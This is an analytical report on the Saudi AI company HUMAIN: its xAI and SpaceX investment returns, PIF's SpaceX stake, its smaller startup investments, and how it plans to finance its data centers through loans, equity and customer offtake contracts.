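SpaceX's draft prospectus from June shows little sign of progress. Its description of the company's ground-based computing names two data centers, COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II, which together provide about 1 GW. At the end of 2025, nearly all of SpaceX's long-lived assets, such as buildings and equipment, were in the United States. But the prospectus would look the same if HUMAIN were going to own the Saudi buildings and rent them to xAI. For now, it is safer to count the 500 MW as an agreement than as capacity under construction.

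The project would be very large for Saudi Arabia, where all data centers combined had 467 MW of capacity in early 2026. At Amin's figure of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, the buildings alone would cost $5.5 billion to $6 billion. Filling them would take about 160,000 GPUs at the ratio HUMAIN uses for its Nvidia systems, which would add $6.4 billion if each GPU costs $40,000. The total would be roughly $12 billion, four times what HUMAIN invested in xAI.

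SpaceX may also need the capacity less than xAI did in November 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, through May 2029, though either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Since SpaceX is renting out its own machines, it may be in no hurry to pay for more in Saudi Arabia, and it now competes with HUMAIN for customers.

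A 500 MW Saudi campus built from scratch would also have trouble matching the pace Musk is used to. SpaceX brought the first part of COLOSSUS online in 122 days by reusing an old factory, and it says a new 100 MW site usually takes about two years.

Some evidence suggests the project will continue, though. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI buildings and equipment in 2025 and plans to keep expanding. Data centers in the Gulf could also serve Grok's users in the region with less delay than American ones. SpaceX could be the unnamed US customer that wants 50 MW of HUMAIN's planned Nvidia systems, but so could many other American companies.

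If xAI becomes a tenant, this will be another case of circular financing, but a fairly safe one. SpaceX had $15.9 billion in cash at the end of March 2026 and raised $75 billion in its listing, so it could pay the rent without help from HUMAIN. A lender would probably accept its contract as security.

### Was it "a home run"?

In venture capital, a home run usually means an investment that returns many times its cost, often ten or more. In November, HUMAIN's stake was worth only 1.35 times its cost.

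Some earlier investors in xAI came much closer. The draft prospectus lists the price of each series, and Series B through E all converted at the same ratio, so it is easy to compare them:

| xAI series | Price per xAI share | Value of $100 invested, at SpaceX's price on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| B | $11.97 | $848 |
| C | $21.65 | $469 |
| D | $36.56 | $278 |
| E (HUMAIN's round) | $75.46 | $135 |

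The Series B investors had bought by the end of 2024, when xAI was younger and the risk was higher. HUMAIN invested after most of the growth in xAI's price. To make ten times its money, HUMAIN would need SpaceX to reach about $1,053 a share, which would value the company at more than $14 trillion.

A tenfold return is probably an unfair standard for such a late investment. Amin can fairly point to the speed and size of the gain. A gain of $1.0 billion in about ten months is over 40% a year, and at the end of June the gain was closer to $1.9 billion. Very few young startups could have taken $3 billion from one investor. The investment is still closer to a quick and profitable trade than to "a home run", and even that description holds only if HUMAIN sells before the price falls much further.

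About $850 million of the gain came from SpaceX listing at a higher valuation than it had at the merger four months earlier. Unlisted shares are often valued cautiously because they are hard to sell, so part of this was probably a reward for holding them until the listing.

It is also hard to tell from the share price how much of the gain came from xAI. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while its satellite internet business, Starlink, made $4.4 billion. HUMAIN invested in an AI company with heavy losses and soon also owned part of a profitable satellite business. Investors may have paid more for SpaceX because it had xAI.

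### PIF's much larger SpaceX holding

HUMAIN's parent, PIF, has a separate stake in SpaceX that is easy to confuse with HUMAIN's. Large investors must report their US-listed shares to the American market regulator every quarter on Form 13F. PIF reported holding 154,146,835 SpaceX shares at the end of June, worth $26.3 billion. Its holding is more than five times HUMAIN's estimated 28.5 million shares.

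PIF's next report, filed on 16 November, showed the same number of SpaceX shares at the end of September. Their value had fallen to $23.25 billion, out of $28.99 billion in US stocks, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026). SpaceX's share of PIF's US stocks rose from 69.5% to 80.2%, even though the stake lost $3.1 billion in value. Ehsan explains that PIF and its partners took the video game company Electronic Arts private in August, which removed a $5.1 billion holding from the total.

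The percentage also covers only US-listed stocks, and SpaceX made up less than 3% of PIF's total assets. By 17 November the stake was worth $21.8 billion. PIF's paper loss since June was about $4.5 billion, more than the value of HUMAIN's entire holding.

PIF has not publicly explained where its shares came from. Gad (2026), in *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June*, describes them as a new investment in the second quarter. That could be misleading. Form 13F covers listed shares, so any SpaceX shares that PIF already owned would have first appeared after the June listing.

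Two reports together can account for the total. Ehsan writes that PIF reportedly owned just under 1% of SpaceX before the listing, and Gad mentions talks in April about buying nearly $5 billion of shares in the listing. At $135 each, $5 billion would have bought about 37 million shares. That leaves 117 million, or 0.93% of the roughly 12.5 billion shares that existed before the listing. This closely matches the stake Ehsan describes, but PIF has not confirmed that it bought shares in the listing.

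They still don't show whether the 154 million shares include HUMAIN's. American rules generally treat an investor as responsible for shares managed by companies it controls, and PIF owned most of HUMAIN on both reporting dates, so it is somewhat more likely that PIF counted HUMAIN's shares. If it did, HUMAIN accounts for about 18% of the holding, and the unchanged total suggests that HUMAIN had sold none of its shares by the end of September.

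If PIF left them out, the two together owned about 183 million shares, worth $25.9 billion at the November price instead of $21.8 billion. Outsiders can't tell which is right, so it is best not to add the two stakes together. PIF also has a small indirect interest through its shares in Kingdom Holding.

### What one late investment shows about skill

A venture fund's main job is to find good companies before their value is obvious. HUMAIN did not have to discover xAI, which was already worth over $200 billion when HUMAIN invested and whose founder was one of the most famous businessmen in the world. Nair also lists other Gulf state investors, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar, among xAI's shareholders.

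Every investor who paid the Series E price, including Tesla, got the same number of SpaceX shares per dollar and the same return per share as HUMAIN. That return reflects how the round performed, so it can't show that HUMAIN chose better than the other investors.

Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, and a shareholder with 1.3% of xAI could hardly have made him merge them. HUMAIN may have invested because it expected the merger, which would show good judgment. But its statement praising the timing came out after the merger, so it is weak evidence that HUMAIN expected it.

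The best argument for HUMAIN is that getting into sought-after deals is a skill in venture investing. Popular startups can choose their investors, and HUMAIN got a large share of a round that included some very well-connected buyers. Its offer of data centers may have helped. If so, that would support Amin's idea that money and computing are worth more to a startup together than separately. It would also mean that HUMAIN's advantage comes from what it can offer startups, which wouldn't show that it can tell which ones will do well.

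Even a skillful choice would be weak evidence that HUMAIN is a good investor. Suppose that a good investor makes money on 60% of late-stage deals and an ordinary one on 50%, and that HUMAIN is equally likely to be either. After one profitable deal, the chance that HUMAIN is a good investor rises from 50% to only about 55%. These percentages are invented, but realistic ones would give a similar result. HUMAIN's smaller stakes in less famous companies will be a better test once other investors have put a price on them.

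## The smaller investments and what each was tied to

HUMAIN's other known holdings are all in unlisted companies, so outsiders can't yet measure their returns. The companies' agreements with HUMAIN are better documented. Between November 2025 and September 2026, HUMAIN announced investments in four companies besides xAI: Luma AI, the London sports-technology firm ai.io, the Saudi software company MOZN and the translation business Arabic.AI. In November 2026 it absorbed CNTXT, a Saudi cloud-services firm, on undisclosed terms. Luma is the only one of the five known to have agreed to take a stated amount of Saudi compute.

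### Luma AI's $900 million round

Film studios and advertising agencies use Luma's video and image software, and Adobe has built its Ray3 model into its products. Luma also wants to train "world models", which learn from video, sound and text how the physical world behaves and could be useful for robotics and simulation. Video contains far more data than text, which is why Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, told Martin (2025) that the company needed "an immense amount of compute" (*Saudi firm backs US AI startup's $900 million fundraise*).

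Luma AI announced its $900 million round on 19 November 2025, with HUMAIN as lead investor. The other investors it named were AMD's venture unit, Andreessen Horowitz, Amplify Partners and Matrix Partners. Luma did not say how much HUMAIN paid, though headlines can give the impression that HUMAIN supplied the full amount. The lead investor usually pays the most. If HUMAIN did, and these five supplied all the money, it paid at least $180 million. At the $4 billion valuation that Bloomberg reported, its stake would be between 4.5% and 22.5%, assuming the valuation includes the new money.

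In return, Luma made what Martin called a "key commitment" to move a large part of its data infrastructure to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN would build a 2 GW computing cluster there, called Project Halo, with Luma as the primary customer. In its own announcement, Luma said only that it will become "a customer" as HUMAIN builds Halo.

The firmer commitment is for 100 MW, the capacity of the joint venture's first data center. Amin said HUMAIN had contracted to supply it to Luma, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). AMD (2025) planned to equip that first phase with its own MI450 chips. Luma would therefore rent machines that use AMD chips, which makes the circular financing in this deal fairly clear.

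Even 100 MW is a lot for a company of Luma's size. Using the earlier rough costs for power, buildings and chips, 100 MW costs about $410 million a year, or $287 million with Amin's 30% discount. At those rates, Luma would spend as much as it raised in its entire funding round in two to three years. It has revenue from subscriptions and business customers, and it may not take all the capacity at once, but it would probably need very fast growth or more investment to keep paying.

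Luma AI has also announced plans for a Riyadh office, which is meant to speed up HUMAIN Create, a joint project to build models trained on Arabic and regional data for businesses and governments. Middle East AI News' *Luma AI secures $900M in Series C round led by HUMAIN* dates Create to June 2025, five months before the investment.

### How much of Project Halo exists

No part of Halo is publicly known to be complete, and HUMAIN has not published a site or an opening date for it. The 2 GW figure was hard to believe from the start, because in the same month Amin gave 1.9 GW as HUMAIN's target for all its data centers by 2030. Halo alone would have exceeded that target, and it would still take up two-thirds of the newer 3 GW target.

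The cost is another reason for doubt. At Amin's price per megawatt, the buildings for 2 GW would cost $22 billion to $24 billion. About 640,000 GPUs at $40,000 each would add nearly $26 billion. The total is around 12 times Luma's value in November 2025, so HUMAIN would need many other customers to fill the cluster.

The systems already running use AMD's MI355X chips, an older generation than the MI450 chips planned for the first 100 MW. The next phase will use the MI400 series, which includes the MI450. According to Pulse 2.0's *AMD, Cisco, And HUMAIN Bring MI355X AI Systems Live In Saudi Arabia*, that phase is expected to start coming online in the second half of 2027. Most of Luma's 100 MW has therefore probably slipped to late 2027 or later, though the joint venture can fairly claim to have kept its promise to begin operating in 2026.

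Luma may already be using some of the older machines. Entarabi's *Luma AI Moves Part of Its Global Computing Infrastructure to Saudi Arabia* reports that the company has begun to carry out its plans to move, based on an interview Jain gave to Al Arabiya. *Luma AI CEO says Humain pact vital for next era* (Jambi, 2026) reports that Jain also praised Saudi investment in energy and computing at a technology conference in Riyadh in September 2026. This is good evidence that the partnership is active, though Jain has an obvious interest in praising his largest new backer, and neither article gives a figure in megawatts.

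Of HUMAIN's known sites, only the campus in eastern Riyadh seems large enough for Halo. MEED describes it as a 6 GW campus, for which HUMAIN was seeking infrastructure contractors in May 2026. The Oxagon campus is too small even when complete, and NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) puts its first phase at only 360 MW. Oxagon's first customer is also a different company, the Dutch cloud provider Nebius.

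### Sport, banking and translation

HUMAIN bought a controlling stake in ai.io in February 2026 for an undisclosed price. ai.io's software analyzes how a person moves from ordinary video, without body markers. One of its products lets football scouts assess players filmed on a phone. HUMAIN made ai.io the basis of a new division, HUMAIN Sport, and offered it access to HUMAIN's infrastructure. The announcement does not commit ai.io to using a particular amount of Saudi compute or opening an office in the kingdom, but HUMAIN could probably arrange both later because it controls the company.

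HUMAIN (2026) announced its investment in the Saudi company MOZN on 3 August, again without disclosing the amount. MOZN has more than 150 customers in finance and the public sector, and its engineers work in clients' offices to adapt its software. The two companies agreed to develop products for preventing financial crime, searching company knowledge and checking regulatory compliance. They will sell these products through HUMAIN's online marketplace for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. MOZN will use the investment to expand outside Saudi Arabia.

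CairoScene's *Saudi Startup MOZN Secures HUMAIN Investment to Scale AI Globally* (2026) agrees with Wamda that the MOZN investment was one of the first through HUMAIN Ventures, a name in use before the large fund. The press release that Wamda reprints doesn't mention HUMAIN Ventures, and the two outlets use almost the same words, so they may have relied on one source. Neither outlet lists the other HUMAIN Ventures investments.

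The Arabic.AI deal followed on 1 September, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). HUMAIN described it as an investment in both Arabic.AI and Tarjama, a closely linked translation business, but did not say how it divided the money. The companies plan to offer Saudi organizations a translation system, a tool that makes old Arabic documents searchable, and AI agents that read and draft contracts. HUMAIN will supply computing and models. Arabic.AI, founded in the United Arab Emirates, has not publicly promised to move its existing operations.

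### Whether HUMAIN bought CNTXT

CNTXT helps companies and government bodies move their computer systems to the cloud. HUMAIN announced on 3 November 2026 that CNTXT had "joined" it. Wamda's *HUMAIN acquires Saudi tech firm CNTXT to expand enterprise AI services* (2026) calls this an acquisition in its headline, but the press release below the headline never does. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تضم إليها "كونتكست" لتعزيز خدمات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) says HUMAIN added CNTXT to its AI ecosystem, which is as vague as "joined".

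CNTXT's staff, products and customer relationships all became part of HUMAIN, which goes beyond a partnership or an ordinary minority stake. "Takeover" is a reasonable description, but it is unknown whether HUMAIN paid for CNTXT or how much of the company it now owns.

CNTXT has described itself as a joint venture between Aramco and the industrial software company Cognite. It joined HUMAIN in the same month that Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN, so Aramco may have handed over its share of CNTXT as part of a wider reorganization. No public document confirms this. If it did, the deal is weak evidence of how HUMAIN chooses investments, because one of HUMAIN's owners already held a share of CNTXT.

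The takeover could also leave HUMAIN selling a competitor's product. In 2023 Google made CNTXT the exclusive reseller of its cloud services to organizations in Saudi Arabia, according to Arab News' *CNTXT named Google Cloud Platform’s exclusive KSA reseller* (2023). It is unclear whether that arrangement continues. The Riyadh-based CNTXT appears to be separate from CNTXT AI (2026), an Abu Dhabi firm that announced an acquisition of its own in June.

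### Testing "We don't do passive investments"

Amin's statement to Martin could mean that HUMAIN always works with the companies it invests in, or that every company must bring compute or staff to Saudi Arabia. The public record supports the first meaning much better than the second.

| Company | Commitment to Saudi compute | Staff in the kingdom | Joint products | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | Yes, 100 MW by Amin's account | Riyadh office planned | Yes, HUMAIN Create | Reuters; Luma AI |
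| ai.io | None stated; may use HUMAIN's infrastructure | None stated | Yes, HUMAIN Sport | HUMAIN |
| MOZN | No amount stated; joint products use HUMAIN's infrastructure | Already a Saudi company | Yes, for banks and the public sector | Wamda |
| Arabic.AI and Tarjama | No amount stated; joint products use HUMAIN's infrastructure | None stated | Yes, for translation and documents | Wamda |
| CNTXT | None stated | Already in Riyadh | Its products join HUMAIN's range | Wamda |

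All five companies have some commercial connection to HUMAIN, as did xAI through its agreement to develop data centers. None looks like a purely financial holding. But HUMAIN chose which deals to announce and could own passive stakes it has never mentioned.

Under the stricter meaning, only Luma clearly agreed to bring something new to the kingdom. MOZN and CNTXT would pass the staff test without hiring anyone. The contracts with ai.io and Arabic.AI may contain promises that are not in the press releases, though HUMAIN had good reason to publicize such promises and did so with Luma. Amin stated the condition two days after the Arabic.AI announcement and was describing a future fund, so the earlier deals did not have to meet it.

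The three smaller investments give HUMAIN software to sell and the startups an introduction to Saudi customers. Large technology companies often buy stakes in smaller suppliers for the same reason. These investments will probably do little to fill data centers. A translation or fraud-detection service might need a few hundred GPUs, which is about one megawatt, so it could take a hundred such companies to match Luma's contract. That is a guess, but the difference would still be large if it were wrong by a factor of ten.

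HUMAIN also attracts partners and customers in which it has no known investment. Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, phased in from the end of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reports that HUMAIN will host the open-weight models of Reflection AI, an American AI developer that may also buy compute from it. The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and KORA partner to build AI-native Linux OS for enterprise* (2026) describes a joint operating system with KORA Systems, a Silicon Valley startup, planned for 2027.

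These deals weaken the argument that HUMAIN needs a $10 billion fund to find customers, but they don't refute it. The Nebius agreement is not final, Reflection has only discussed buying compute, and Luma's contract is twice the size of Nebius's. A binding Nebius contract on normal terms would be better evidence of demand than Luma's, because HUMAIN did not help finance Nebius.

### Stage, size and geography

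When HUMAIN announced its xAI investment, it described itself as able to support companies "across multiple stages of growth", according to Zawya's *HUMAIN backs xAI with $3bln Series E investment*. So far it has mostly chosen established ones. Luma was worth $4 billion, MOZN was nine years old, and Arabic.AI dates from 2008. HUMAIN is not known to have made any seed investments, which are small, early investments in startups that may not have a product yet.

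HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI and between $180 million and $900 million into Luma, so xAI makes up 77% to 94% of the two together. The other investments are probably far smaller. Hancock reports a total of $10.25 million for six Saudi startups in August 2026, the month of the MOZN deal. If MOZN is one of the six, HUMAIN paid less than $10.25 million for its stake. But MOZN may not be included, because such totals often leave out deals with undisclosed amounts.

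HUMAIN's first three investments were in American and British companies. All three it has announced since February 2026 were in Gulf companies, two Saudi and one Emirati. The war may have made foreign startups more cautious, or HUMAIN may have wanted products for its Saudi customers after spending so much on xAI, but three deals are too few to tell. HUMAIN has no known holding in France or in East or South Asia, although Amin's plans have included France and Asia.

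## How HUMAIN pays for its data centers

HUMAIN wants outsiders to pay for much of its data center construction while it invests $10 billion or more in startups. Banks usually lend only part of the cost of a data center, and the owner supplies the rest as equity, which nobody has to repay but which takes the first losses. HUMAIN can't use the same money for both startup shares and data center equity.

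PIF paid for most of HUMAIN's early growth, but it now wants the companies it owns to ask it for less money. In August 2025 it disclosed an $8 billion writedown on its giga-projects, large construction projects that include NEOM. Hancock reports that PIF is scaling these projects back and limiting capital spending across its companies. This comes at an awkward time for HUMAIN, which has yet to do most of its construction spending.

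The government also has less to spend. Its oil revenue fell about 23% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026), although Aramco's net income rose 34% over the first nine months of the year. PIF may still put more money into HUMAIN. It said its agreement to sell 70% of the football club Al-Hilal to Kingdom Holding fitted its strategy to "redeploy capital within the Saudi economy", and HUMAIN is one domestic company that could benefit.

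### What 3 GW would cost

In May 2025, Amin estimated that 6.6 GW would cost $77 billion, or about $11.7 million per megawatt. The figures from 2026 are similar or somewhat lower. The firmest comes from a contract with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company that is building 250 MW for HUMAIN. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) puts the contract's value at $2.34 billion, or $9.4 million per megawatt. The original order was for 50 MW at an estimated $501 million, according to Middle East AI News, which is slightly more per megawatt.

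| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amin, May 2025 | $11.7 billion | 6.6 GW of planned data centers |
| Amin, September 2026 | $11 billion to $12 billion | Data centers, apparently without chips |
| Tender at Al Sa'ad, 2026 | $10 billion | Engineering and construction of 100 MW |
| Al Moammar contract, August 2026 | $9.4 billion | Design and construction of 250 MW |

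The $77 billion probably excludes chips, since it matches Amin's current figure for construction alone. One of HUMAIN's new loans gives an idea of the price of chips. It provides up to $293 million for about 25 MW, or $11.7 million per megawatt, which matches the 2025 estimate only by coincidence.

At these rates, the buildings for 3 GW would cost $28 billion to $36 billion. The chips would cost another $35 billion, but HUMAIN won't have to buy all of them because the hyperscalers that rent its buildings bring their own GPUs. HUMAIN has not said how much of the 3 GW they will take.

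Data center costs in the United States are hard to compare with HUMAIN's. BCG's *AI Data Centers ME* mentions a $27 billion joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl for a "gigawatt-scale" campus in Louisiana. That looks far more expensive than HUMAIN's projects, but the campus may be larger than one gigawatt, and the price may cover items that HUMAIN's building contracts leave out.

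### The money HUMAIN has and the money it hopes for

| Source of money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | About $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus assets | Closed |
| Infra loan for chips | Up to $293 million | Signed; amount borrowed so far unknown |
| Infra loan for grid connections | Up to $373 million | Signed; amount borrowed so far unknown |
| Blackstone's AirTrunk | About $3 billion at first | Signed in October 2025; amount spent unknown |
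| Package arranged by Goldman Sachs | At least $5.3 billion | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Data center fund | $2.5 billion at first | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Stock market listing | Unknown | Planned by 2029 |

PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025 and took about a year to complete the deal. The cash is new money for HUMAIN rather than a payment to PIF. According to the owners' press release, reproduced by Abdel Azim, Aramco will also contribute computing and digital assets. The release gives no value for these assets, so the full price of Aramco's 49% stake is unknown.

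Aramco can easily afford HUMAIN's $2.6 billion. In the third quarter, Aramco had $28.2 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). At that rate, it generates $2.6 billion in less than nine days. But the release mentions cash only for 2026, and HUMAIN will need far more in the years after.

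The two loans come from the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, a state lender chaired by the Saudi economy minister. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) calls them the first under Infra's program for AI data centers. They follow a non-binding agreement from January, which AFP reported as up to $1.2 billion for as much as 250 MW of capacity. The signed loans amount to a little over half of that sum.

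The smaller loan pays for GPUs, while the larger one pays for substations, transmission lines and connections for up to 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). This split is unusual. Neither side has published the interest rate, the length of the loans or the security behind them.

The Aramco deal and the Infra loans, $3.3 billion in all, rely on money from the Saudi state or a company it controls. HUMAIN may be drawing less on PIF, but it has not yet reduced its dependence on the state by much.

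AirTrunk is the clearest case of foreign funding. The company, owned by Blackstone and Canada's largest pension investor, will help finance, develop and operate data centers across the kingdom. In Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025), Amin said the effort would probably grow and might bring in other firms, such as BlackRock. It is unclear how AirTrunk and HUMAIN will split the initial $3 billion. The full sum would pay for the buildings for 250 to 270 MW of data center capacity at Amin's prices.

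The $2.5 billion fund would finance the 250 MW of data center capacity that Al Moammar is building, and the project could later grow to 1 GW. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says that the Saudi investment bank BSF Capital would manage the fund and raise both debt and equity. BSF first needed approval from the Saudi market regulator. Approval could take two or three months, so if BSF applied in early September, it could start approaching investors in November or December.

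At that size, the fund could cover all of the $2.34 billion construction contract, and HUMAIN would then need to raise money mainly for chips. The fund may have originated in the January agreement with Infra. The announcement, quoted by SpaceDaily, also proposed an investment platform open to Saudi and foreign institutions.

Federico Maccioni, citing two people who knew of the plan, reported for Reuters in May 2026 that HUMAIN had hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package of at least 20 billion riyals (about $5.3 billion). Ismail (2026) adds in *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain's data centers* that the package would help pay for 2 GW of data centers and GPUs. At the rates above, 2 GW with chips would cost $42 billion to $47 billion, so $5.3 billion would cover about an eighth of it.

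The stock market listing is furthest away. Tala Michel Issa quotes Amin as saying in October 2025 that "in three to four years, this company needs to be listed", both in Saudi Arabia and on Nasdaq. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would give HUMAIN permanent capital and audited accounts, which would also make its debt cheaper. But he sees a problem with asking the public to invest in the middle of construction. Other Saudi companies have postponed listings because of the war, including a contractor that could have raised up to $800 million.

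The amounts in the table add up to about $14 billion, though some may overlap, since Goldman could be arranging loans for the same buildings that the fund would finance. If HUMAIN could spend all of the $3.3 billion from Aramco and Infra on construction, it would pay for the buildings for roughly 270 to 350 MW of data centers, about a tenth of the 3 GW target. The real gap is smaller, because PIF has not published its contributions and partners such as DataVolt presumably pay for part of the joint sites. HUMAIN also has four years to raise the rest.

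Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt. The estimate assumes that developers complete about half the capacity they have announced. The firm sells advice on raising debt, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but borrowing three-quarters of the cost is not unusual for a building with reliable tenants.

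If HUMAIN borrowed in the same proportion, it would need about $7 billion to $9 billion of equity for the buildings for 3 GW of data centers, and Aramco's cash would cover around a third of that. At the same ratio, the $3 billion HUMAIN put into xAI could instead have supported another $9.6 billion of loans. Together, the investment and loans would have covered at least a gigawatt, excluding chips. If HUMAIN sells its SpaceX shares at a profit and spends the money on construction, the xAI investment will have delayed the data centers but left more money for them.

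### How a customer's contract becomes a loan

Amin told Martin that HUMAIN had been able to borrow faster "because all of these offtakes are bankable". An offtake agreement is a customer's long-term promise to buy capacity, and it is bankable if a lender will accept it as grounds for a loan. HUMAIN has not published its contracts, but loans of this kind usually work as follows:

1. A customer agrees to rent capacity for, say, ten years and to pay even if it leaves the space idle.
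2. The developer sets up a separate company to own the site and the contract, which keeps them apart from its other debts.
3. The lender works out how much rent will remain after running costs. It then sets the loan so that repayments use only part of that income.
4. The separate company pledges the building and the contract to the lender. The customer often pays its rent into an account that the lender controls.
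5. The developer spends the loan on construction and repays it from the rent.

In a hypothetical example, a 50 MW building costs $575 million. The customer pays $90 million a year and supplies its own chips. Running costs are $15 million a year, which leaves $75 million of income. A cautious lender wants $1.30 of income for every dollar of repayment, so it limits repayments to about $58 million a year. Over ten years at 7% interest, that is enough to repay a loan of about $405 million, or 70% of the building's cost. HUMAIN supplies the other $170 million and keeps about $17 million a year while it repays the loan.

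The customer's finances matter to a lender as much as the rent does. A lender can be fairly sure that one of the world's largest technology companies will still be paying in year ten, but much less sure that a startup will. It would therefore lend less against the same contract with a startup, or charge more interest.

### If the customer leaves or the site is damaged

If the customer in the example leaves after three years, HUMAIN will still owe about $311 million. The customer would normally have to pay compensation, but it might pay almost nothing if it is bankrupt. To keep up the repayments, HUMAIN would need a new tenant paying at least $73 million a year, 19% less than the old rent. Rents could fall further in a glut of computing capacity, and the lender might then have to accept smaller payments or take over the building and sell it.

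Loans for chips are riskier than loans for buildings, because GPUs lose value much faster. In August 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, took out a roughly five-year, $2.6 billion loan. The customer contracts behind it last only about three years on average, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The lenders are therefore relying on CoreWeave to keep renting out its aging chips after those contracts end. Infra may be taking the same risk with HUMAIN's chips, depending on how long the loan and HUMAIN's customer contracts last.

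If the site is damaged, the customer may want to stay but can't use it. Contracts often excuse both sides from their obligations during a war, so the rent can stop while the loan repayments continue. In the example, each month of closure costs HUMAIN $7.5 million in rent. A little over two months would use up its $17 million surplus for the year, and it would then have to find other money for the repayments.

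Insurance can cover repairs and lost rent, but ordinary property policies usually exclude war. Separate war cover tends to become expensive near a conflict. Since drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, lenders have had a real example to consider when setting terms. It is not publicly known what war cover HUMAIN has, or whether the Saudi government has promised to pay for damage.

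Lenders may be relying on HUMAIN's owners more than on its customers, as Nexithon Technologies argues. Shareholders don't have to repay a company's debts unless they guarantee them, and neither Aramco nor PIF has announced a guarantee, so Nexithon overstates the case when it calls Aramco's balance sheet "the collateral". But a lender could reasonably expect the state to rescue a company whose chairman is the crown prince, and might charge less interest for that reason.

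### Who has agreed to buy

| Customer | Capacity | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | 100 MW | Contracted, according to Amin |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Part of a plan announced in October 2026; terms unknown |
| SpaceX, through xAI | More than 500 MW | Agreement to develop jointly; no lease known |

The first three add up to 200 MW, about 7% of the 3 GW target. Luma is a young company that HUMAIN helped finance, so its contract is probably worth less to a lender than its size suggests. Nebius's agreement concerns the campus that HUMAIN and DataVolt are building at Oxagon. Nexithon Technologies calls the agreement a framework in one place and a signed offtake in another, and "framework" is the safer description.

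Amin said the contracts behind HUMAIN's borrowing were with some of the world's largest technology firms. Neither Luma nor Nebius is among the largest, though the unnamed American customer could be. Issa reports that HUMAIN had partnered with Google by October 2025 and was planning a major collaboration with Amazon's cloud business. Such partnerships can include long leases, but they can't be counted as offtake without a stated capacity or length.

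HUMAIN will also use some capacity for its own models, and Aramco expects to use HUMAIN's infrastructure for industrial AI. Aramco can certainly pay, but as an owner of HUMAIN it may accept a price that an independent customer would not. Its contracts would therefore be weaker evidence of demand in the open market.

### Bankable demand or empty buildings

Investors are eager to put money into AI data centers. *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (Khan 2026) reports on a $500 billion funding pool organized by Nvidia, whose chief executive said that none of the six financing firms he called turned him down. Investors are also still willing to lend to Saudi Arabia despite the war. According to Hancock, the government sold $3.25 billion of Islamic bonds in early September 2026, its first foreign debt sale of the war, and received orders for about five times that amount.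 HUMAIN, however, is a riskier borrower than the government.

There are also reasons to expect customers. Alvarez & Marsal notes that Saudi rules favor cloud services and keep sensitive data in the country, and that hyperscalers increasingly rent buildings in new markets. It also calculates that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data center capacity per person, against about 50 in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The low Saudi figure doesn't necessarily show unmet demand, since a country may have few data centers because its companies need few.

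Infra's lending rules give some support to Amin's claim. When a loan closes, customers must have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or be in advanced negotiations for it. If Infra applied this rule to HUMAIN, the company had at least some serious customers in November. But negotiations can fail, and a state lender may be more lenient than a private bank.

The opposing argument is that HUMAIN is building faster than it can find customers. Nexithon Technologies contrasts the grid loan, sized for 1 GW, with the 25 MW of chips, and notes that Nebius would fill half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, not half of HUMAIN's 3 GW. The contrast is slightly unfair, because grid equipment takes years to arrive and $373 million is only 3% to 4% of what the buildings for 1 GW would cost. Ordering the connections early makes sense even if the tenants are uncertain.

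The Al Moammar contract is a better reason for concern. HUMAIN increased it from 50 MW to 250 MW in August 2026, and none of the customers in the table is publicly connected to the project. The contract is worth about seven times Al Moammar's 2025 revenue, so even if HUMAIN has a tenant, the tenant might have to wait if Al Moammar struggles with the larger job. HUMAIN may have customers it can't name, since large technology companies often keep their leases confidential. It could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the share of each site that customers have contracted to rent, without naming them.

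Public information makes demand for the first few hundred megawatts believable, but for most of the 3 GW, the evidence is still Amin's claim that he sells capacity before he installs it.

### Where the venture fund's money would come from

No public source shows who would pay for the venture fund. Amin told Martin that it might be larger than the planned $10 billion, but named no backers. Most of the money described above is unsuitable for the fund. Infra's loans are for chips and grid connections, and AirTrunk's money and the $2.5 billion fund are for data centers. The listing is planned for 2029, too late for a fund that Amin wants to launch in 2026.

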